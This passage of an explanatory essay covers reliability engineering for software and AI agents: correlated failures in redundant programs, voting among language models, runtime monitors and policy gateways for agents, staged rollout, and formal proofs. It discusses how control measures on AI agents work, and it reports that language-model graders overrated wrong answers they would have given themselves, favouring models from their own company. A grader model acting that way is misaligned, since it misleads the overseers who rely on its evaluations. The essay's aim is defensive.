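The squared average is the chance that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance raises that chance because some inputs are harder than others. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely in a real problem. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too, even if the teams never communicated.

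Suppose that 2 percent of the retailer's requests come from customers with two accounts, and that half of all the agents engineers might build would choose the wrong account. Every agent handles the other requests correctly. The mean difficulty is 1 percent, so multiplying two agents' failure rates gives an estimate that both will fail on 0.01 percent of requests. The variance adds 0.49 percentage points, so both agents fail on 0.5 percent of requests, 50 times the estimate.

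When a customer has two accounts, each agent independently has an even chance of choosing the wrong one, so a majority vote among three agents would be wrong half the time, just like a single agent. If 60 percent of agents would choose the wrong account, the majority would be wrong about 65 percent of the time. Voting reduces errors on inputs that most versions get right and increases them on inputs that most get wrong.

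The penalty can shrink if the teams work in different ways. Littlewood and another statistician, Douglas Miller, extended the model to two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The chance that both programs fail is then

E[θ_A(X)] · E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

If inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent programs would. For example, one agent might identify customers by their order history and the other by their billing address. It is hard to know beforehand that two methods have different weak points. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

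Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether diverse software is worth the effort. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus uses it in its flight controls, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. Such mistakes would end up in every version of the software.

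### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies might seem to be independent versions, since different people built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions by counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

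| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Once the researchers had allowed for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed more often than others by only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, so buying from several suppliers helps less than one might hope. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies. Mistakes in a leaderboard's answer key could explain part of this pattern, because accurate models that agreed on the true answer would be counted as sharing an error.

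Kim and colleagues measured whether two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Both matter for voting. If the wrong answers differ, no answer wins and the retailer can send the request to a person, but if they match, the error goes through and appears independently confirmed. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) likewise finds that recurring wrong answers influence the outcome of votes among a fixed number of language-model answers.

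The same problem arises when one model grades another's work. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. It therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from its own company.

### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

An agent writing a program can fail in more ways than a model choosing among four answers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that most research on AI-written code measures how often the code is correct or how varied it looks, and neither measure shows whether the programs fail on the same inputs.

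Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They gave the original missile specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to a million random cases. Of those 48, 27 never failed and one failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

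That excess looks smaller than in 1986, but the single very bad program inflates the prediction, so comparing pairs of programs is clearer. In 158 pairs, the two programs came from different coding tools and each failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same cases. Changing the programming language didn't remove the overlap either.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry problem. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault can report that the points don't fit when they do.

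The researchers then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Voting cut the average from 387 failures per million cases to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.3. More than half of the original 387 came from the one very bad program, which two better ones could easily outvote.

About two thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed on about 416 cases on average, and at most 419. Voting therefore removed most of the individual faults but had little effect on the shared one. Choosing the best tool would have worked better than voting among all of them, since none of the 11 admitted programs built with OpenAI's Codex ever failed. But the retailer would know this only after running a million tests with a trusted oracle.

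This is a single small problem, and all the models had probably learned from similar text. Still, programs written with different tools, models and programming languages went wrong in the same way. An engineer might learn more from studying where such programs disagree than from the vote. When 30 programs draw one circle and 18 draw another, someone should check the specification and the geometry before choosing between them.

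### A million steps without an error

Voting among copies of a single language model has nevertheless succeeded on one very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER, which used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

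Each move was a separate task in which the model received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated each task until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and the only alternative is one particular wrong answer. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The sequence that ends correctly has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The chance of choosing the right answer is therefore

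pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

A model that errs once in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes in the million-move puzzle. If each move must win by two votes to be accepted, the expected number of mistakes falls to about one. With a lead of three, it falls to about 0.001. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a longer puzzle needs few extra votes per move.

Voting works only if the errors are mostly random slips. In a trial, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Long answers were also a sign of confusion. Those over about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong about 10 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for shorter answers. MAKER discarded overlong and badly formatted answers before counting the votes,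 which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The puzzle suited voting in several ways:

- Each step was tiny, and the prompt contained everything needed to decide it.
- The researchers supplied a correct strategy, so the model had to carry out a plan and not invent one.
- A move either matched another exactly or didn't, which made votes easy to count.
- At each step, the right answer was more likely than any wrong one.
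- The researchers knew the right answers and could measure the model's error rate before choosing the required lead.
- Asking again changed nothing, because a discarded answer had never moved a disk.

Some of the retailer's work is like this. Copying an address from a form into the database is a small step with one right answer, and the agent can propose it several times before anything changes. But when the agent has to decide which of two accounts a customer means, the information it needs may be missing. If the model usually guesses wrong, more votes will make the wrong choice almost certain. MAKER would also have followed a faulty strategy as reliably as a correct one.

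Breaking the work into small steps is also essential to keeping the cost down. If each agent made many moves before the vote, its whole sequence would have to match another agent's exactly, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

### A tested channel and a simple one

Adding more versions of the same kind does little to protect against shared mistakes. Engineers can instead pair a complicated system with one simple enough that it may have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how reliable such a pair can be. The idea came from the protection system for the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B, which has two separate channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is hard-wired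 and much simpler.

Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the chance that A fails when a shutdown is needed, and let p_B be the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. The reactor is in danger only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

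P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels, because a demand that defeats one is probably hard for the other. They can, however, multiply channel A's failure rate by the probability that channel B is imperfect, because whether B contains a fault is settled once it has been built and doesn't depend on the demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*.

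Littlewood and Rushby give an example in which channel A fails once in 1,000 demands and channel B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these gives one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, for a total of one in 50,000. A proof that cut B's chance of imperfection from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would only roughly halve that total, because the allowance for common causes would remain.

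They describe such a common cause in an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever was rated healthier. The chosen computer gave correct commands but couldn't send them to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel, but the warning system was designed to ignore that device unless both fuel computers had failed. The faulty rule for deciding when a computer was healthy therefore disabled both the fuel control and its backup. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

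The retailer could build a similar pair. Channel A is the agent, whose 30,000 clean trials support an upper bound of one wrongful mass deletion in 10,000 changes. Channel B is the runtime monitor, a short program that blocks any change deleting more than 50 records. If a formal proof and a careful review leave a 1 percent chance that B has a fault that could let such a deletion through, multiplying the two probabilities gives a bound of one harmful mass deletion in a million changes. Testing the agent alone to that level would take 300 days of traffic.

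The one-in-a-million figure averages a 99 percent chance that B stops every such deletion and a 1 percent chance that B lets some or all of them through, in which case the retailer might lose records as often as once a day. It therefore doesn't describe a steady rate of one deletion every 100 days. The tests limit the damage if the proof turns out to be worthless, but they can't rule out one deletion in 10,000 changes, so the proof still matters. The proof is also relatively easy to produce, because it covers a short program with a simple rule rather than the agent.

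The one-in-a-million figure applies only to the harm that B is built to stop, not to harmful changes in general. B can also add errors, such as blocking a legitimate clean-up of old records. A program that refused every change would prevent every deletion, so somebody has to measure the false alarms too.

Redundancy can also protect against errors in something that a proof takes on trust, such as the compiler. In *Galápagos*, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) had language models write variants of existing C functions, some in other programming languages, and used formal verification to show that the variants computed the same results. They then ran several variants side by side. A proof about the source code doesn't guarantee that the compiler translates it correctly, but a compiler bug that mistranslates one variant may leave the others intact. In their tests, the combined programs were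 protected against real bugs in Clang, a widely used C compiler.

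## What do staged rollout, monitoring and undo add?

Testing and voting schemes are meant to keep a faulty change from taking effect. Engineers who add staged rollout, monitoring and undo assume that some faults will get through anyway, and try to limit the harm. They don't have to know beforehand what the fault will be. Going back to the old version works as well for a misread specification as for a coding mistake, provided somebody notices the problem while there is still time to undo the damage.

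### The harm formula

A rough formula shows what these methods change:

expected harm ≈ fault rate × share exposed × time until detected and reversed × harm per failure.

The fault rate here is the number of failures a day that a new version would cause if it handled all the traffic. Suppose a new version of the retailer's agent handles all 10,000 changes a day and puts 2 percent of them on the wrong customer's account, causing 200 failures a day. If staff need two days to notice and go back to the old version, and each failure costs 50 euros to put right, the expected harm is 200 × 1 × 2 × 50, or 20,000 euros. If the new version handles only 1 percent of the requests, the second factor falls from 1 to 0.01, and the expected harm falls to 200 euros. Halving any of the four factors halves the harm, so faster alarms can reduce it as much as better tests.

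According to *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), Google's reliability engineers estimate nearly the same quantities for each risk: how often a failure happens, what share of users it affects, and how long people take to detect and repair it. A log that arrives five minutes late, for example, adds five minutes to the detection time of every alarm that relies on it. Sachto counts a problem as repaired once it no longer affects users, and staff can usually reach that point sooner by restoring the old version than by finding the cause.

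The factors also affect one another. When the new version of the agent handles fewer requests, it causes fewer failures for anyone to notice, so detection takes longer. Suppose staff become suspicious after ten wrong changes and then need 12 hours to switch versions. With all the traffic, the new version makes the first ten wrong changes in 72 minutes and another 100 while staff respond, for a total of 110. With 1 percent of the traffic, it takes five days to make the first ten and makes only one more during the response, for a total of 11. Cutting the traffic a hundredfold has cut the harm only tenfold. If the switch were automatic and took a minute, the total would be about ten in both cases. A small first stage therefore helps most when reversal is slow, or when a fault affects everyone before anybody can react.

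### Shadow running and canary releases

In shadow running, engineers send a copy of each real request to the new version, compare its answer with the old version's, and throw the new answer away. A week of this would give the retailer 70,000 comparisons. If the versions disagreed on 1 percent, someone would have to review 700 cases, which would take about twelve hours at a minute each.

Shadow running doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make. It is also awkward for systems that keep records, because the two versions can affect each other through anything they share, as Google's *Canarying Releases* warns. A shadow agent also has trouble with jobs that take several steps. Its first change never takes effect, so the records it reads at the second step don't include that change.

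In a canary release, engineers compare the new version with a control group that still uses the old one. Google gives the example of a new version that fails on 20 percent of requests and receives 5 percent of the traffic. The overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which staff could easily mistake for ordinary noise. If they measure each version separately, they see a 20 percent error rate in the new version and almost no errors in the old one, a gap large enough to trigger an automatic rollback. Google prefers this side-by-side comparison to measuring before and after a release, because traffic on a Monday differs from traffic on a Sunday even when the software stays the same.

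Google's automated service tests only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control group, not whether either is healthy (*Canary Analysis*, 2018).

A canary also needs enough traffic to expose a fault. The retailer might give a new version 1 percent of requests for a week, then 10 percent, then half. If staff would recognise every harmful change and see none in a week, the 3/n bound gives the highest fault rate still compatible with that result.

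| Share of requests, for one week | Changes made | Highest fault rate compatible with a clean week | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 fault causes no harm that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 1 in 230 | 50% |
| 10% | 7,000 | 1 in 2,300 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 35,000 | 1 in 12,000 | practically none |

The 1 percent stage would quickly expose the version that gets 2 percent of its changes wrong. It would miss a 1-in-1,000 fault half the time, but the 10 percent stage would almost certainly find it, while the fault was causing about seven harmful changes a week instead of the 70 it would cause at full release. The agent's normal harm rate of one in 100,000 is too low for any stage to measure. Staged rollout protects the retailer against a version clearly worse than the last one. This is still valuable, because most incidents at Google, by its own account, start with the release of a new program or configuration.

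### CrowdStrike's missing stage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. Several times a day, the company sends out files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed computers worldwide.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault back to February. A new type of rule was defined with 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for five months because every rule had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field. The testers had used wildcards there too. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in field 21. The program read past the end of its list of values and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's validation tool had passed the file because the tool was written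 to expect the program to supply 21 values.

Several measures that take little effort would have prevented this. A property-based test that put varied values in every field would have reached the fault, whereas CrowdStrike's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases. An attempt to prove that the program never reads outside its list would have failed and exposed the mistake. A check of the list's length before each read, which CrowdStrike added six days after the crash, would have stopped the program from reading outside the list.

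A staged rollout would have limited the damage even if nobody had thought of field 21. CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind, according to its preliminary review (CrowdStrike, 2024). The rule files did not go through these stages.

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). In those 78 minutes the file reached about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1 percent of customers' machines, about 85,000 would have received it in the same time. The number could have been far smaller, because machines crashed soon after receiving the file and a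 few hundred crashes would have clearly shown that something was wrong. Even 85,000 crashed computers could be a disaster if some of them ran a hospital, so it makes sense to start with the company's own machines.

Replacing the file took 78 minutes, but it didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for manual repair. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, ten days later. Microsoft observed that organisations with recent restore points, which are saved copies of a computer's earlier state, recovered faster.

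Both companies have since changed their practice. CrowdStrike now sends rule files to successively larger groups and waits to check the results after each step. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can set their own schedule or keep a particular version, and the software enters a safe mode when it detects repeated crashes. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them. Microsoft also built a way to send repairs to computers that can't start, and has begun to let security products run outside the kernel. Running outside the kernel reduces the harm per failure, because a fault is more likely to crash one program than the whole machine.

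### Amazon's proved engine on live traffic

Amazon used proof, shadow running and a gradual increase in coverage on one piece of software, the engine that decides whether each request to its cloud business, AWS, may access a customer's data. The engine makes more than a billion decisions a second. After about a decade, its engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change wouldn't disturb an existing customer. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years building a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, as they describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025).

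They first wrote a specification of what the old engine did and proved that the new engine's code matched it for every possible input. They then checked the specification itself, and early tests on generated requests found 13 differences between it and the old engine. The generators needed careful design, because the engine would refuse a purely random request at once and most of the code would never run.

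Throughout 2023 the new engine ran in shadow mode alongside the old one, at first on 0.1 percent of samples and eventually on all of them. This exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by a wrong or incomplete specification rather than a faulty proof or tool. For instance, the engineers had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the proofs simple, reasoning that a new policy takes seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. But the old engine kept milliseconds, so the two engines sometimes gave different answers.

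The eighth and last version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ samples. AWS then switched to it in early 2024 and ran the old engine as the shadow for another month, again without finding a difference. By the 3/n bound, 10¹⁵ matching samples still allow one mismatch about every four days at a billion decisions a second. The true limit is probably looser, because real traffic repeats and the samples aren't independent. The proof covers requests that nobody has sent yet, but it can't show that the specification describes the old engine. The comparison on live traffic is good evidence that it does for the requests customers actually make.

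Chakarov and colleagues also used the proofs to make the engine faster between shadow runs. None of these optimisations caused a mismatch, and the finished engine was about three times as fast as the old one. About a third of the effort went into testing and validation, a large share for code that already had a proof.

### Limits on a running agent

After the rollout, the retailer's agent still makes a harmful change about once every ten days. The retailer can limit the damage each one does before anyone reacts, and keep a way to undo the change.

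A rate limit restricts how many changes a faulty agent can make before anyone notices. The agent normally makes about seven changes a minute. If it got stuck in a loop and made 100 a second, it would make 30,000 in the five minutes before a delayed log raised the alarm. A limit of 20 a minute would hold that to 100. The monitor blocks any command that deletes more than 50 records, but 20 commands deleting 50 records each would still remove 1,000 records a minute, so the retailer should also limit total deletions per day.

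Restoring a backup can undo more than the agent's mistakes. If the retailer copies its database every night and the agent ruins a table at six in the evening, restoring the copy also erases the day's orders. Saving the old value of each record just before the agent changes it works better, because staff can then reverse only the agent's work. They still have to correct any later changes that depended on it. For example, if the agent merged two customers' accounts a week ago, both customers may have placed orders since. If staff find and fully reverse nine out of ten harmful changes, fewer than four a year remain.

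### Checking each action against a policy

Permission checks run before a change takes effect. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts each tool call an agent makes and allows or denies it under the company's rules. In an example from Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an agent with a refund role may issue refunds only below 200. The check runs outside the agent's code, so it works the same way however the agent was built.

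AWS lets people write such rules in ordinary English and converts them into Cedar, its formal policy language. Someone should still read the result, because a phrase like "no large refunds" has to become a number. Cedar combines proof with testing. Chakarov and colleagues explain that its developers proved important properties of a specification in Lean and wrote the working engine by hand in another language. The developers compare the engine with the specification on random inputs.

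Checking one call against one rule doesn't require a proof, but proofs help answer questions about the rules themselves. Suppose a manager edits the retailer's policy so that the agent can process returns, and a reviewer wants to know whether the new policy allows any deletion that the old one forbade. A test could try a few thousand calls, while an automated reasoning tool can settle the question for every possible call, and always reaches an answer if the policy is written in a suitable language. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) gives this as a reason for using Cedar in OpenShell, NVIDIA's protected environment for running agents. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to permission changes for agents that run for a long time.

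More such products appeared in late 2026. AWS's Greenlight uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break a company's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Google's preview product instead uses a second language model to judge each call (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). A judge model can apply a rule that nobody knows how to write formally, such as a ban on misleading customers, but it can also misjudge a call and may well make the same mistakes as the agent.

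Many useful rules depend on what the agent has done before. A limit of 200 on each refund doesn't stop the agent from issuing a thousand refunds of 199. To prevent that, the checker has to keep a running total, which makes it more complicated and adds places for errors. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine that keeps such a record and comes with a machine-checked proof. It runs the agent's actions in a transactional sandbox, an isolated copy of the system whose changes either all take effect or all disappear. Undoing changes inside the sandbox therefore takes almost no extra work, but this doesn't extend to changes outside it.

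### A simple controller behind a complex one

Stopping is usually safe for a database agent, since delaying an address correction does little harm. But an aircraft can't stop in flight, so its engineers need a backup system that can take over. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program too complicated to prove correct, and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange the list but not add, remove or alter anything. The wrapper then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program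 does, and is usually fast.

Simplex checks whether the system could still be brought back to safety after a command. This is easier than checking whether the command is the right one, which may be impossible for a machine that moves. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the system back to safety. A monitor lets the complex controller's command through only if every state the system could reach before the next check is in R. If the system starts in R, it stays in R at every step, so the simple controller can always take over in time. The backup design that Ammann described and Mobileye's rule for following distance work the same way.

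Boeing gave the 777 a second, simpler controller, though it decided against having separate teams write the same software. Sha says the simpler controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years, and that the newer controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the older one can handle. In such a design, he says, faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, and the simple part must run in time and work correctly under every fault the engineers have assumed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't have to offer the same functions as the complex one, which is a large part of why people can verify it.

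*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two machines with neural networks behind such a monitor. One balanced a pendulum, whose equations are simple enough that the researchers could calculate a region from which the backup controller would recover. The other was a small rover. The researchers couldn't write equations that covered every dangerous situation for it, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. The backup prevented failures in both machines, but the rover's limits depend on the engineers' judgement about what is dangerous.

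The monitor can run quickly. In tests on mobile robots, the one in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 at worst. The larger drawback is that it restricts the complex controller. If engineers can certify only a small region for the backup, the complex controller has to stay inside it, even where its own plan would have worked. Jäger and colleagues reduce this restriction by giving the robot several backup controllers to choose from.

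*GURU* (2026) applies the pattern to language-model agents in aerospace and other critical engineering. The agents propose actions, validated algorithms serve as a backup, and a rules engine chooses between the two. The retailer could use this pattern by defining R as the set of states from which staff can restore the data. The monitor would then allow a deletion only if the system had already saved a copy of every affected record. Like the 50-record limit, this rule is simple enough to prove.

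### Where containment fails

Some acts can't be undone. The retailer can correct a record, but it can't take back an address it emailed to a stranger, and it may never recover a refund sent to the wrong person. In 2017 a failure in Google's login system logged out millions of users and reset 32,000 home routers to their factory settings, according to Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*. Fixing the login system doesn't restore the routers' old settings. A canary reduces the number of irreversible acts but not the harm each one does. Delay can help, because a retailer that holds refunds until the end of the day can cancel them before then, but customers would wait longer for their money.

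Other harms don't affect the measurements. A canary that compares error rates would miss an agent that constantly sent refunds to the wrong customers, so people have to review the individual changes. In the 1 percent stage the agent makes 100 changes a day, and one employee could review all of them in under two hours. If 2 percent of the changes were wrong, that employee would have an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong change on the first day. If one in 1,000 were wrong, the first would take ten days on average to appear.

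A fault may also appear only at full scale. Google notes that performance problems typically show up under heavy load. Suppose the new agent locks a table for two seconds with each change. Nobody would notice at 100 changes a day, but at 10,000 the table would be locked for more than five and a half hours in total, and customers couldn't check out during that time. Engineers can generate artificial traffic to look for such faults, but Google warns that doing this on a billing system might charge real credit cards.

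Finally, an agent can do all its damage in a single step. A limit of 20 changes a minute doesn't help if the first change deletes the whole customer table, and an alarm five seconds later is no better than one an hour later. The retailer then needs a backup of the data, or a check that blocks the command before it runs.

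## What do proofs catch that tests miss, and at what price?

When a single failure can't be undone, engineers have to find the fault before the program runs. A proof can rule out a fault for every input, but until recently proofs cost so much that few companies considered them. In 2026, AI models began to write proofs about software already in use, including libraries that people had fuzzed for years. This makes it possible to compare the methods on the same code.

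### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

The largest comparison comes from a project Anthropic published with Theorem, a formal methods company, in October 2026. The researchers started from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Libraries in OSS-Fuzz come with short test programs, called entry points, that pass the fuzzer's bytes to part of the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 entry points, in 123 libraries, free of crashes within stated limits. The work took a few weeks.

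A fuzz test already contains most of a theorem. It has an input, which can be any string of bytes, and a program to run on it. It also has a rule for what counts as failure: a crash, an invalid use of memory, or a failed assertion, which is a check that the programmer wrote into the code. The researchers only had to replace "the inputs tried" with "every input". If B is the compiled test program, the theorem is:

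for every input x shorter than 64 MB, running B on x ends in a normal exit.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a noticeable share of them.

The theorems are about compiled instructions for RISC-V, a family of processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But they rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, in which the program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. Claude wrote the proofs, and the Rocq proof checker verified them.

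Most computers that use these libraries don't have RISC-V processors, and a proof about the RISC-V version doesn't cover the version compiled for another processor. But a mistake in the source code usually affects both versions, so the bugs that Claude found and fixed matter to more people than the guarantee does. Proofs may eventually cover more of these computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof about a complete program for x86, which is much more common than RISC-V but has instructions that are harder to model.

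### Where a proof gets stuck

An attempted proof can expose a bug by getting stuck. For example, the decompressor for text made of letters reads a digit and a letter at a time. Suppose we want to prove that it never reads past the end of an input of length n. For a pair that begins at position i, counting from zero, the program reads positions i and i + 1, so the proof must show that i + 1 < n.

The prover can establish that i is even, because the program starts at 0 and moves forward by 2, and that i < n, because otherwise the program would have stopped. If n is even, then i is at most n − 2 and the proof succeeds. If n is odd, i can equal n − 1, and the program reads one character too many. The proof therefore stalls at a particular step because it lacks the fact that n is even. That missing fact shows which input breaks the program and how to repair it, by rejecting inputs of odd length.

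A fuzzer would find this mistake in seconds, since half of all lengths are odd. Suppose the decompressor also has room for only 100 MB of output and doesn't check whether that space is full. Each pair of characters can produce nine letters, so the output can be four and a half times as long as the input, and the program fails only if the input is longer than about 22 MB. Fuzzers usually work with much smaller inputs, because large ones take longer to run, so a fuzzer might miss this fault for years. An attempt to prove the program correct for all inputs under 64 MB would fail because of this fault, since 32 million pairs can produce 288 MB.

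Users might hit the second fault much sooner than the fuzzer does. A large map stored as text, with a letter for the terrain in each square, will have long runs of the same letter and could overflow the output the first time someone opens the file.

### What the proofs found in real libraries

Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on Anthropic's work using AI to formally verify existing software. One bug let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a library that reads XML, and others were logic errors.

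This is strong evidence that proof finds bugs that years of fuzzing miss. It is much weaker evidence that proof prevents accidents, because nobody has measured how often ordinary inputs would trigger these bugs. If a popular library crashed once in a million uses, its users would have noticed within days. So the remaining bugs probably cause crashes less often than that, cause no visible failure, or depend on inputs that only an attacker would construct.

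In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions line by line into Lean from CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code. They tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before having agents prove properties of it. By November, a second agent had reviewed and approved 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of the program. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways that ordinary Python code can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

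"Ordinary" here means code that anyone can write without special access, whether or not everyday programs contain it. Andrews and Zhang say that there are hidden bugs in odd cases, such as when an object changes a dictionary while Python is searching the dictionary for that object. Few programmers would do this on purpose, but one could do it by mistake.

Testing also found differences after a proof in the Anthropic project. OpenNET reports that the researchers generated an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows CPython's behaviour, and then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed for 99.95 percent of the programs, and the other 0.05 percent, about 850 programs, involved known edge cases. A company relying on the interpreter would still want to know whether its own programs involved those cases.

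### Four faults in a blockchain

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, describes four faults in enough detail to examine what would have triggered each. Monad is fast partly because its computers agree on the order of payments before carrying them out. When they accept a payment, they check the sender's balance from three blocks earlier, and the sender may have spent the money since. Each account therefore keeps a reserve of 10 MON, Monad's currency, for fees. If the network accepts a payment whose sender can't pay the fee, the computers stop processing the block and the chain halts.

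The engineers wanted to prove that the sender of every transaction accepted on Monad could pay its fee. In July 2025, while they were still writing the proof by hand, they found a flaw in the design. After each transaction, it checked only the sender's balance. But a user can let a program act on their account, so Bob's transaction could cause a program to empty Alice's account. If Alice's transaction came next, she couldn't pay the fee.

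A second flaw was in a planned feature that would let users change the size of their reserve. For about three blocks after a user raised the reserve, the network could accept a payment that couldn't cover its fee.

The third fault was in the code, although the design had a proof. Monad runs transactions in parallel using provisional balances, then checks whether its assumptions about those balances were right. A new feature let code record a weak assumption, such as "at least 1 MON", when the exact balance didn't matter. Programmers working separately on the reserve check didn't know that their code now had to request the exact balance. One computer on the test network crashed. The others kept running because the fault appeared only with particular timing.

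The fourth was in storage code. A proof about the code exposed undefined behaviour, which means the rules of C++ don't determine what the program will do.

| Fault | What exposed it | Claude Opus 4.8's ordinary review | What could trigger it without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checked only the sender | Proof of the design | Missed it | A program empties an account whose owner has a payment waiting |
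| Raised reserve | Proof of the design | Found it | A user raises the reserve and soon makes a payment |
| Missing balance assumption | Crash on the test network | Missed it | Ordinary transactions with unlucky timing |
| Undefined behaviour in storage | Proof of the code | Missed it | Possibly a change of compiler |

Honest users could plausibly have triggered at least the first three. This is better evidence about accidents than a count of library bugs, because a halted chain affects everyone who uses it. Another blockchain, Sui, halted in May 2026 after violating a similar property.

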